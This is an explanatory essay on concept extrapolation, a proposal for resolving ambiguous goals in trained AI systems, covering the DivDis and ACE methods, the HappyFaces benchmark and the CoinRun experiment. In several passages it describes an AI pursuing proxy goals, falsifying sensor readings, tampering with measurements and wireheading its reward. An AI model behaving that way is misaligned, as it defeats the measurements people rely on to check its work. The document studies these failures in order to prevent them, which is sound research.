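# Can concept extrapolation resolve goal underspecification in trained AI models?

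## The problem of ambiguous goals and the proposed solution

Concept extrapolation is a proposed method for keeping an AI system directed at its intended goal in situations its training did not cover. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Its main proponents are Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who founded the company Aligned AI to develop it. They start from the problem that training examples often fit more than one goal and do not show which one the designers intended.

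In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gave the example of an image classifier trained on smiling faces with the word HAPPY written across them and unsmiling faces with the word SAD. If it sorts further pictures of this kind without error, it may have learned to recognise expressions or to read the word. The perfect score doesn't show which, because face and word have always agreed. Only a conflicting picture, such as a smiling face marked SAD, would reveal the difference. Even then, nobody could call the answer wrong without knowing what the designers wanted, because reading captions is also a sensible task for a classifier.

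Underspecification means that several functions or goals fit the training data equally well, as they do here. If the designers wanted the model to classify expressions, then reading the word is a proxy goal, which matches the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Describing only two possible goals is a simplification, since a model could also separate the two groups using any part of the picture that differs reliably between them. Armstrong told AXRP that counting only two reflects a human judgement about which features matter.

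When several goals fit the training data, the one a network learns depends largely on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest feature that fits the labels. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer on the proposal, describes a hypothetical classifier that must separate pictures of wolves on snow from pictures of foxes on grass. The classifier can do this by telling white from green, which is much easier than telling wolves from foxes. It then mislabels a fox on snow as a wolf.

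### Goal misgeneralisation

A classifier with a proxy goal mislabels pictures, but an agent (a system that takes actions) with a proxy goal can do more damage because its skills still work. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They point out that an agent that loses its competence can only cause accidents, whereas one that competently pursues the wrong goal can steer towards arbitrarily bad outcomes.

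Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, a paper about a platform game of that name, put the idea in symbols. R is the intended reward and R′ is a different one, the proxy; each assigns a number to every action in every state. E is the set of training environments and E′ the set of new ones. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Write πᴿ for a policy that earns as much of R as possible on average, and πᴿ′ for one that does the same for R′. The sign ≈ means "behaves roughly like". An agent with policy π misgeneralises its goal if some R′ exists for which:

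On E: π ≈ πᴿ′ ≈ πᴿ

On E′: π ≈ πᴿ′ ≉ πᴿ

In training, an agent pursuing R′ acts the same way as one pursuing R, so watching the agent doesn't show which goal it is pursuing. In the new environments, the agent still acts as if it were pursuing R′, but an agent pursuing R would act differently.

Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because for almost any behaviour, including helpless flailing, one can write a reward function that rewards exactly those actions. Almost any failure outside training would then count as goal misgeneralisation. The earlier definition by Langosco and colleagues guards against this by comparing how probable the agent's behaviour would be under a mixture of goal-seeking agents with how probable it would be under a mixture of unoptimised "devices". Goal misgeneralisation then requires both low reward in the new setting and behaviour that the goal-seeking mixture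 explains better. This comparison is often infeasible to calculate in practice, and they did so only in a small gridworld.

Both definitions concern agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term in its title for any learning system, including classifiers like the one trained on faces. Langosco and colleagues took the term from this paper for a later version of their own. Shah, Varma and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Its behaviour has to be consistent with the wrong goal and inconsistent with the right one, but it doesn't need an inner representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue one.

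### Model splintering

Armstrong attributes this failure to the concepts in which goals are defined. In 2020 he introduced the term model splintering for what happens when those concepts break down because the world, or the AI's model of it, has changed. Franklin and colleagues illustrate it with death. Doctors once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and coincided with everything else people meant by the word, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. On this view, nearly every human concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features, and it splinters when those features stop occurring together.

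Armstrong's examples come mostly from physics. He told AXRP that energy before relativity and energy after it are not exactly the same thing, but the continuity between them is clear, and the old concept has one real successor. Temperature has two successors, the physicist's quantity (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and the feeling of hot and cold, which now belongs to the study of the brain. Neither is a wrong way to extend what people used to mean by a hot day. He places all such cases on a continuum, from trivial changes, such as a car in a new colour, to changes in our understanding of what the world is made of, where it may be quite unclear how to extend a concept.

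He also built a formalism in which a model consists of features, a range of environments where the model holds, and a probability distribution over the features' values. The ideal gas laws, for example, are a model that predicts a gas's pressure from its volume and temperature. A second model describes the gas as atoms bouncing around. Translating between the two sets of features makes it possible to transfer probabilities from one model to the other and compare them. If the gas has one kind of atom, the ideal gas laws reappear as a statistical summary of the second model, which is then a pure refinement of the first. If the gas has several kinds of atom, the two models may disagree slightly, which reveals an error in the first.

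The same correspondence between models can be used to extend rewards. Let q map each finely described situation e* to its coarse counterpart in the old model. A new reward R* extends the old reward R if R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) wherever such a counterpart exists. The old reward splinters when it has several natural extensions that disagree about situations the old model did not cover. In the faces example, the coarse model has a single feature, "happy picture", and the finer one has two, expression and word. Rewarding smiles and rewarding the word HAPPY both extend the original reward, but they conflict on a smiling face marked SAD. The extensions must be natural because otherwise any arbitrary exception to the old rule would count as a rival extension.

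Armstrong told AXRP that he was not sure the formalism was useful except as a thinking tool. Because it is general enough to express any change of model, toy cases where extrapolation fails are about as easy to construct as cases where it succeeds. In talk slides hosted by the Topos Institute, he lists "easy universality" among the formalism's properties and concedes that transitions between models are "not so easy to understand". He expected experiments to settle more than theory would.

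### Extending a concept past the break

Concept extrapolation responds to splintering by extending a concept or goal from the setting where it was defined to settings where the old definition no longer settles how it applies. Franklin and colleagues add that the extension should preserve as much of the meaning as possible. Value extrapolation does the same for the concepts on which values or rewards depend. They give the example of an AI tasked with lowering atmospheric carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors. While the AI cannot touch the sensors, the readings match the carbon dioxide level. Once the AI's growing abilities let it falsify the readings, they can change without the level changing, and the goal has to be extended to either the readings or the actual level.

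People extrapolate concepts too. Armstrong told AXRP that his favourite success is the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He regards it as a fairly straight line, even though the result was far from what the writers meant. He admits that judging whether an extrapolation went well requires values, which themselves need extrapolating.

The proposal is closely related to several other machine learning methods. One is the detection of unfamiliar inputs, which flags data unlike a system's training data. But an input's unfamiliarity doesn't determine whether it is ambiguous. A detector may flag a badly lit photograph of a smiling face marked HAPPY as very unusual, even though both candidate goals (goals that fit the training data and could be the intended one) give the same answer for it. The goals conflict on a smiling face marked SAD, although all its parts are familiar.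 A detector also wouldn't identify the possible goals.

Researchers working on robustness try to keep a system accurate when the data change. They usually assume that the training data already determine the right answer, and their methods have a modest record. Armstrong and colleagues cite a comparison in which various approaches hardly beat the baseline on images. Concept extrapolation overlaps with this work, since Franklin and colleagues themselves describe splintering as a variation of the familiar out-of-distribution problem, but it adds the requirement for an explicit set of candidate goals.

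Bayesian value learning starts with many hypotheses about what people want, gives each a prior probability, and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. It needs all the hypotheses in advance, because a goal missing from the initial set has probability zero and no evidence will raise it. Armstrong called the ready-made prior "a bit of a cheat" in an interview with AXRP. He wants a process that generates hypotheses as needed, but that someone who knew the final values could describe in retrospect as Bayesian learning.

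### The company and the argument

Gorman was living in San Francisco when she met Armstrong, according to Fortune (2023). He had been a senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked on risks to human survival. Their company launched in February 2022 as a benefit corporation (EA Forum, *Aligned AI*), with Gorman as chief executive. She said in a University of Oxford interview (EnSpire Oxford, *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*) that they funded it through bootstrapping and angel investors. They planned to build scalable alignment methods and distribute them to developers of powerful AI. In March 2022 Armstrong repeated the company's founding claim that solving value extrapolation is "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". The first experiments used image classifiers because these were the easiest place to start and had some commercial promise.

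"Almost sufficient" is a strong claim, and it rests on several separate ones. Set out as an argument, the proposal runs:

1. Training data fit several goals.
2. Ordinary training silently picks one of them.
3. New data reveal the ambiguity.
4. Some method can list candidate goals, and the list includes the intended one.
5. The system can choose among the candidates, or combine them, safely.
6. The system will then pursue the result.
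7. All this carries over to far more capable AI.

The argument fails if any step fails. A good list of candidate goals is of little use if the system keeps pursuing something else. A method that works on photographs may also fail at what Nate Soares calls the sharp left turn, a predicted point at which an AI's capabilities generalise widely but its alignment does not. The first two premises have the strongest evidence.

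Researchers can easily construct training data that fits several goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in computer-generated mazes, always placing the cheese in the upper right corner, so "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" both fitted every training maze. In another experiment the target was a yellow diagonal line at a random position, so "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" fitted equally well. Because the researchers engineered these coincidences, these experiments don't show how often they arise in ordinary data. Franklin and colleagues describe a medical case in which the ambiguity was unintended. A classifier seemed to be good at detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, until analysis revealed that it was detecting chest drains. Chest drains treat the condition, so the classifier was finding patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

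Langosco and colleagues also argue on general grounds that such coincidences are common. In their account, goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Almost any real task needs varied training, and complex environments contain many proxies. These conditions do not guarantee failure, because the agent might still learn the intended goal. But proxies are often easier to learn, because they use simpler features or bring reward more often along the way. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for descendants but produced creatures that care more about food and love.

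The same mazes support the second premise. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner. When they offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where the red line blocked the way. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and its training method. The agent gave no sign that there had been a choice to make. Most machine learning methods don't provide for such a sign, because they produce one candidate and stop, as Armstrong told AXRP. Methods that train several models together produce a few more.

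In a variant of the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. Going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese, even in training, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. Underspecification is therefore only part of the problem. A complete list of the goals that fit the training data would exclude reaching the corner, yet ordinary training could still produce an agent that heads there.

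## Generating the possible goals

Concept extrapolation needs a list of candidate goals before anyone can choose among them. Armstrong told AXRP that many people focus on the choosing, but that getting the right candidate onto the list is harder. If an AI is hesitating between making people happy and making videos of happy people, he said, most of the problem is already solved. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took the same view in an independent study, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, because no selection step can make up for a candidate that the search never found. The approach therefore depends heavily on whether new data reveal the ambiguity and whether some method can turn it into a list that includes the intended goal.

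### How DivDis works

The main technique for producing lists of possible goals is diversification, which means training several predictors that all fit the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled data (examples from the new setting that come without correct answers). *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced a diversification method called DivDis and illustrates it with a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. An unlabelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to show that recognising the animal and recognising the background are different tasks.

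DivDis uses one network with several heads, which are small output layers that each give their own answer from the same shared features. Training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

fᵢ is the i-th head, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights the researchers set. L_xent is the usual penalty for wrong answers on the labelled data, so every head has to fit the training set. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much knowing one answer helps you predict the other. L_reg grows as a head's proportions of "cow" and "camel" answers on the unlabelled data move away from the expected ones, which are usually those of the training set. Without L_reg, a head could fit the training set and then answer "cow" to every new picture, because a constant answer has no mutual information with another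 head's answers.

Rewarding disagreement directly would be simpler. But a head can disagree with another on every picture just by reversing its answers, and then both heads rely on the same features. Mutual information treats the reversal as a copy. Suppose that two yes-or-no features each apply to half of the unlabelled pictures, and that they conflict on a share r of them, which is the mix rate. Two heads that track these features perfectly share this many bits of information:

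I(r) = 1 + r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

Identical heads (r = 0) and exact opposites (r = 1) both share 1 bit of information. Independent heads, which disagree on half of the pictures, share 0 bits. At a mix rate of 10%, heads that have learned both features perfectly share about 0.53 bits. They can reduce the penalty to zero by also disagreeing on another 40% of the pictures, where the true features agree, so the penalty pushes them away from the right answer. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proves that the true features achieve the lowest possible penalty at only one mix rate, which is 50% when the features are balanced. This is why DivDis does best near 50%.

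After training, DivDis finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads differ most, obtains labels for a few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, and in one experiment a single label was enough. They also prove an upper bound on the number of labels needed when the pictures are chosen at random, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of heads. If the best head is always right and the next best is right half the time, 36 random labels are enough to identify the best of two heads with 95% confidence, and 72 are enough to identify the best of 200. When one candidate on the list is clearly better than the others, picking it takes few labels, as Armstrong's view implies.

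### The 2022 results

Most of the experiments used training data that the researchers had made completely ambiguous. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, and the training set of its fully correlated version shows waterbirds only on water and land birds only on land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis scored 82.4%, while three ensemble methods, which also train several models, scored between 33% and 36%. A model that relies on the background can score below the 50% expected from guessing because it is wrong on nearly every picture where the bird and background conflict. One of the ensembles used the same selection step as DivDis but reached only 36.0%, so the gain came from the diverse heads and not from the extra labels.

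Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on data in which the coincidence arose naturally. On Camelyon17, where a classifier has to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital absent from its training set, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, against 86.7% for the next best method that used unlabelled data. The improvement was small on chest X-rays, where classifiers had learned to detect drains instead of collapsed lungs. For patients without drains, the probability of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one rose from 0.717 to 0.737. To get this improvement, the researchers balanced the unlabelled images between patients with and without drains, which required knowing in advance that drains were the proxy.

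DivDis did poorly on the standard version of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits whose training data include some conflicting examples. It scored 55.0% on the worst group, against 81.1% for JTT, which trains a second time with extra weight on the examples it first got wrong. The researchers had tuned both methods on worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing the groups. When they tuned on average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%. When conflicting training examples exist and someone has marked them, a method that uses them can do much better than diversification.

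The most direct test of whether the list includes the intended goal used four features. Each picture was a collage of a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph of an object, and all four predicted the label equally well in training. With four heads, the best accuracy for each feature was 99.4% for the digit, 75.1% for the house number, 66.1% for the clothing and 53.4% for the photograph. Guessing gives 50%, and the upper bound for the photograph was 68.7%. The unlabelled collages combined the features freely, which exposed the ambiguity, but no head did much better than chance on the photograph, the hardest feature, so a designer who wanted the photograph classified would have had no good candidate to choose.

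### HappyFaces and low mix rates

A deployed AI is unlikely to find conflicts in half of its new cases. Aligned AI built the HappyFaces benchmark, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, to test algorithms on data where conflicts are rarer. The labelled set has smiling faces marked HAPPY and unsmiling faces marked SAD. The unlabelled set has all four combinations of expression and word, but the algorithm isn't told which combination each picture has. It has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. A validation set with equal numbers of each combination then tests both.

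The baseline is 0.75, which an algorithm can reach without separating the features. For example, two classifiers that both rely on the word get every word and half of the expressions right, an average of 0.75. Aligned AI reported 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, the lowest rate at which its method passed 0.9. Over mix rates from 0% to 30%, the method averaged 0.903 (normalised area under the curve, where 1 is perfect), about 61% of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score. This is a good result at mix rates where DivDis has the wrong target, but the task has two prominent features and the algorithm is told to find two.

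The company had not yet published its method at the time. In 2025 Daniels and colleagues published ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. ACE trains its heads to disagree more confidently, but only on the unlabelled pictures where they already disagree most. The number of pictures it picks depends on an assumed minimum mix rate. With 100 pictures and an assumed minimum of 10%, it picks five where the first head should answer no and the second yes, and five where the answers should be reversed. Heads that have learned the true features incur no penalty as long as at least five pictures of each kind exist. If the assumed minimum is 50% and only ten pictures conflict, ACE trains the heads to disagree on 40 pictures where they should agree.

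The experimental results matched this arithmetic. Across six image and language datasets, ACE with an assumed minimum of 10% beat the other methods at a true mix rate of 10% and lost accuracy as the rate rose. With an assumed minimum of 50%, it was the best method at rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that. ACE therefore replaces DivDis's fixed assumption with one that the user must set. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with several assumed rates and looking for the point where its loss on held-out data gets worse. This worked very well on artificial composites and moderately well on more realistic images. However, they knew the true rates when they chose the cut-off, which they call somewhat ad hoc. Aligned AI partly funded the study.

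Independent tests confirm how much the mix rate matters. Benoit and colleagues compared DivDis with D-BAT, a method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that trains models to disagree as much as possible. On composite images of digits and vehicles, D-BAT did best when the two features always conflicted, and DivDis did best when they conflicted half the time. At other mix rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and neither adding predictors nor changing the weight of the penalty restored it.

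### Which features belong on the list

Two heads are enough for HappyFaces only because people see two features in it. Armstrong described an even simpler case on AXRP. An image of two zeros, one above the other, is labelled "zero", and an image of two ones arranged the same way is labelled "one". People see a top digit and a bottom digit, but the upper left curve of the top zero would also be enough to sort the images, as would hundreds of other fragments. His answer is that which of these features matter depends on the unlabelled data. If many unlabelled images show a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, the useful candidates are the top digit and the bottom digit. If they instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different features vary independently and the list of candidates should change.

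This makes the problem manageable, but the list is complete only relative to the data the system has seen. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, raised a harder version of the problem. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger, reaches a new length almost every day. Any goal could continue as before or reverse once the ledger passes a length it has not yet reached, and both versions fit everything so far. Armstrong agreed that the set of possible extrapolations is huge and growing, but said he needs only some of the much smaller set of acceptable ones. He would rule out sudden reversals by penalising complexity and by drawing on evidence about human values, which seldom flip for no reason. When Filan asked how to write that into code, Armstrong suggested scoring candidates on several such criteria together. So people have to judge what a reasonable goal looks like before there is a list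 to choose from.

Benoit and colleagues also prove that, for n new examples with yes-or-no answers, there can be 2n − 1 candidates such that any two agree on at most half of the examples and none does better than guessing. For instance, if the right answers for two pictures are yes and yes, the candidates no-no, no-yes and yes-no differ from one another as much as the method requires, but none gets more than one picture right. DivDis finds meaningful candidates only because networks tend to learn some features rather than others. The simplicity bias that leads ordinary training to a proxy goal therefore also helps diversification work.

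In the comments on the benchmark's announcement, Koen Holtman doubted that it was about unfamiliar situations. He thought it looked more like clustering, the old problem of sorting unlabelled data into groups. One could sort the HappyFaces images into four clusters and use the labelled set to recognise the two that appear in it. The other two clusters can be assigned to HAPPY and SAD in two ways, and each assignment gives one of the desired classifiers. He didn't expect this simple version to win, because its clustering step ignores the labels, which specialised algorithms can use. He also remarked that a buyer would want a safety product to include knowledge of its domain, though using it in a benchmark would be cheating.

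The company replied that it had intended HappyFaces as a toy model of monitoring. Engineers who know the domain would train and watch a system, and the method would help them detect and correct unexpected splintering. Holtman accepted this framing, but his technical point still holds, since success on HappyFaces may show only that an algorithm can find four well-separated groups. A real set of photographs might divide more naturally by age or lighting than by expression. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in ACE, whose heads can learn to disagree about unrelated features as long as they still fit the labelled data.

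### Pretrained and larger models

The choice of network also affects which candidates appear. Benoit and colleagues ran DivDis and D-BAT with a range of architectures and pretraining methods, and found that the second-best choice scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower than the best. No network was best on both of their datasets, and the one with the highest score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, did badly throughout. Adding more candidates did not help DivDis, which with its second-best network scored 49.4% on fully correlated Waterbirds with two heads and 48.4% with five. The researchers also built two sets of unlabelled data for the same training set, and found that the better network for D-BAT depended on which set it used. A simple network scored 89.2% with the first set and 55.4% with the second, while a more elaborate one scored 56.7% and 77.0%.

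Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on language models, using a problem closer to the concerns of alignment. In measurement tampering, a model has to tell a good outcome from one that only looks good because an agent has interfered with the measurements. This is a small version of the problem of the falsified carbon dioxide sensors. The models had 350 million and 1 billion parameters, and about 10% of the apparent successes in the untrusted data were fake. ACE beat DivDis and the simple baselines on both tasks. On one, it came within a percentage point of the best method, which looks for cases where several measurements contradict one another. ACE doesn't need such contradictions, so it might still work against an agent that leaves no traces of failed attempts. But the researchers gave ACE the direction in which the candidates would disagree, since tampering can make a bad outcome look good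 but not the reverse.

Diversity can also arise in larger models without a penalty for agreement. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, attached 100 heads to a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. A fixed random network added to each head kept the heads from becoming identical. They then gave more weight to the heads that agreed with a few new labels. With ten labels for each type of task, accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 88.4% to 89.7% for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 94.0% to 95.0% for one with 8 billion. The best possible weights would have given 93.1% and 97.2%, so the heads contained useful alternatives that ten labels were not enough to fully identify.

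These gains came from disagreements among people about what makes a good answer. On four datasets where the kind of data had changed instead, such as wildlife photographs and satellite images, reweighting the heads did no better than a plain average. Lee and colleagues suspect that the heads could not express the right behaviour, in which case no weighting could recover it. Large pretrained models may therefore make it easier to list alternatives already in their training data, such as different people's preferences, but these results are weak evidence that they would list a goal that nobody had yet had reason to distinguish.

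### When no data separate the goals

All of these methods need data on which the candidates conflict. Benoit and colleagues found that both DivDis and D-BAT fall to the level of guessing as the mix rate approaches zero, because the intended feature and the proxy are the same on such data. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that when a model learns from several environments, the right feature can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data if the misleading feature behaves the same way in all of them. If the environments differ enough in this respect, the amount of data needed falls as the difference grows. In one setting it is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures the difference, so halving γ quadruples the data required. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

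Researchers have tried to diversify models without collecting separate new data. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) train models to disagree on the hardest training examples, which let them apply diversification to ImageNet. This can make use of rare training examples in which features conflict, but a fully correlated training set contains no such examples. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* describes a way to create them. At certain stages of training, an image generator can produce new combinations of features even though it has seen only correlated ones, and an ensemble can then learn to disagree on these synthetic images.

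Aligned AI likewise aims, in the long term, for a method that notices the ambiguity from a single image, or from a hypothetical one that the system predicts it might meet. This is important for agents because the first case in which the sensor readings differ from the actual carbon dioxide level may be one in which the AI has already falsified the readings. The list of candidate goals would then arrive too late. The system could imagine such a case earlier, but only if its model of the world already represents the readings and the gas level as things that could differ.

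## Choosing among the possible goals

In 2023 Aligned AI tested whether an agent could choose one of its candidate goals and then pursue it. The agent played CoinRun, a computer-generated platform game.

### The CoinRun experiment

A CoinRun agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past lava and monsters, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. Langosco and colleagues showed that if the coin is always at the right-hand end in training, the agent learns to run right and ignores a coin placed elsewhere. Both "get the coin" and "go right" fit the training levels.

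Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 levels of this kind. They tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. An agent that just runs right will collect many coins in passing. A baseline agent that chose at random between three rightward moves scored 55.50%, and the standard agent may have done better only because it avoided lava and monsters. In one level, the standard agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, even though the coin was in view behind the agent.

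The ACE agent began with the same kind of training. It then explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward, moving mainly right, and saved images from the first 50 timesteps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards. R₀ corresponded to going right, and R₁ to getting the coin.

The researchers tried two ways of choosing. In the first, a person looks at two images, each showing a situation that scores highly under one of the candidates, and provides a single bit of information by picking the one that deserves the reward. Once R₁ was selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 timesteps on the new levels, using its own estimate of R₁ as the reward. In the second, a "prudent" agent maximises the average of R₀ and R₁ without asking anyone to choose.

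| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over the baseline | Gain over the standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (random rightward moves) | 55.50% | – | – |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 points | – |
| Prudent | 65.42% | 9.92 points | 6.29 points |
| ACE with one bit of feedback | 71.70% | 16.20 points | 12.57 points |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. That figure compares the two agents' margins over the baseline, 16.20 points for the ACE agent and 3.63 for the standard agent. In total, the ACE agent got about a fifth more coins than the standard agent, and it still missed the coin in 28.30% of levels. Subtracting the baseline makes sense, because coins collected in passing are weak evidence of an agent's goal. But with a margin as small as 3.63 points, the ratio is sensitive to small changes in the standard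 agent's score. If that agent had scored one point lower, the same ACE result would have been a six-fold improvement.

The paper doesn't give a score for an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels. Without that upper bound, it's unclear how many of the remaining failures come from a wrong goal and how many from a lack of skill. The paper also gives no error bars. With 50,000 test levels, random sampling of the levels would typically move a score by only about 0.2 points, so the ranking of these four agents is secure, but another training run might produce a better or worse agent. The ACE agent also trained on the new levels, which the standard agent did not. This extra training was only a two-thousandth of the original amount, so it probably explains little of the gain, but giving another agent the same extra training with R₀ would have tested this.

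The agents' behaviour is better evidence that the goal changed. In the level where the standard agent got stuck against the wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin. An agent whose only goal was to go right would have had no reason to turn back. In another level, the standard agent stayed on the left, away from some monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin next to them. These examples are hand-picked, but they are consistent with the scores.

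The prudent agent achieved half of the direct gain without any human answer. The test understates the agent's success because it counts only coins, while the agent was pursuing both the coin and the right-hand end of the level. If touching the coin ends the level, as it does in Langosco and colleagues' version, an agent pursuing both goals has to reach the right-hand end first and then go back for the coin past the same hazards.

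Outsiders could not check the result at the time because ACE was proprietary. Jeremy Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that a patent was pending. Armstrong told him that the agent had made good progress even with half of the 50 examples, and that the company wanted it to find the right objective the first time it encountered unfamiliar data. The new levels contained no rewards, so ACE could not learn from them that the coin was the right goal. A person supplied that information, although Kahn described ACE as testing its hypotheses against the new data until one fitted.

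With the 2025 paper by Daniels and colleagues, other researchers can build the part of ACE that produces candidates, though the paper still describes the method as patent pending. The paper includes no game-playing agent, and no one seems to have published an independent reproduction of the CoinRun result.

### Asking a person, and the alternatives

One bit was enough because there were only two candidates. The number of answers needed grows slowly as candidates are added. Three yes-or-no answers can pick out one of eight candidates, and ten can pick out one of about a thousand. It is harder to ensure that the person can recognise the right candidate from what they see. Recognising it is easy in CoinRun, since anyone can tell a coin from a wall. But a single image is compatible with many rewards, and a choice between two images doesn't let the person answer "neither".

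Armstrong told AXRP that asking a human to choose is a stopgap for AIs "much dumber" than people, but will ultimately not work. The CoinRun paper says in a footnote that the agent will eventually choose for itself, but leaves this to later papers. Daniels and colleagues still use a few correct labels from the new setting to pick a candidate, or keep all the candidates as a measure of uncertainty.

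One of Armstrong's alternatives is to idealise human feedback, so that the AI follows the answers people would give under conditions they would consider better. This requires knowing when people's actual answers are reliable. Armstrong points out that this would be easy with the real human value function, because feedback is reliable exactly when it points towards that function. He acknowledges that idealising feedback is another extrapolation problem, since nobody has that function.

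Armstrong would also like to use a formula to rule out some bad candidate goals. The most important is wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of how its reward is measured instead of doing what the measurement was meant to track. For example, an AI trained on videos of happy people might fill the universe with such videos. Wireheading is hard to rule out with evidence because it always fits the training data perfectly. He hopes to define it without referring to human values, based on the idea that capturing a measurement affects a small, simple part of the universe, while the intended goal concerns a much larger part. He gave 40% odds that a clear enough formula exists.

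If it does, he expects the next strongest candidate to be close to what people want. Actual human happiness explains the videos far better than stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. He called this a strong belief that he had not proved. But other candidates lie between the videos and real happiness. Making real people smile for the camera, for example, would fit the videos very well and affect a large part of the world. The size criterion could also exclude harmless goals, such as keeping one painting safe.

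### Pursuing several goals at once

An AI that cannot identify the right goal could try to do acceptably under all the plausible ones. Armstrong is optimistic about this because human values tend to have diminishing returns. He told AXRP that most people have never worked out how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but that most of the answers they might give would not lead to a world without art or without people. He suggested adding the logarithms of the candidate goals' scores, though he called this kind of conservative combination more of a placeholder than a full method.

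Suppose an AI has one unit of resources to divide between two goals, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and each goal's score equals its share. If the first goal gets x, the plain weighted average is

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

This keeps rising until x = 1, so the first goal gets everything and the second gets nothing, despite its 40% weight. The weighted sum of logarithms is

0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x)

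The slope of 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x) is 0.6/x − 0.4/(1 − x), which is zero at x = 0.6, so the first goal gets 0.6 of the resources and the second gets 0.4. Neither goal gets a zero share, because the logarithm of a share falls without limit as the share approaches zero.

Using logarithms also keeps the split from depending on the units. If you measure the second goal in units half as large, its scores double, and the plain average becomes 0.6x + 0.8(1 − x). The second goal then gets everything, although nothing about the goals has changed. In the sum of logarithms, the doubling only adds a constant, so the split stays the same. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a score of zero, and negative scores have no logarithm.

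The prudent CoinRun agent used a plain average of its two goals and still did fairly well, probably because the goals hardly conflict. An agent can often reach both the wall and the coin in the same level. Armstrong gives paperclips and human flourishing as an example of goals that are easy to combine, since a capable enough AI could produce plenty of both. When goals do conflict, caution leaves less for the intended one. If ten equally weighted candidates share a fixed pool of resources, the intended goal gets a tenth, and so does any harmful candidate.

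### The blockchain objection

Filan used the Bitcoin blockchain to show how many goals can fit the same past, and the example is an even greater problem for averaging. Suppose one candidate goal always rewards a high bank balance, b. Another rewards a high balance until the blockchain passes a certain length and a low one after that. Beyond that length, the equally weighted average is ½b + ½(−b) = 0, so the AI has no reason to prefer one balance over another. Averaging could cancel out the value of human happiness in the same way.

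Taking logarithms doesn't solve this. If both scores run from 0 to 1, so that the reversed candidate's score is 1 − b, the sum of their logarithms is highest at b = ½, and the AI aims for a middling balance. Armstrong conceded on the AXRP podcast that conservative combination doesn't really work for strictly opposed values, and gave the example of combining a wish for human happiness with a utility function that values extreme suffering.

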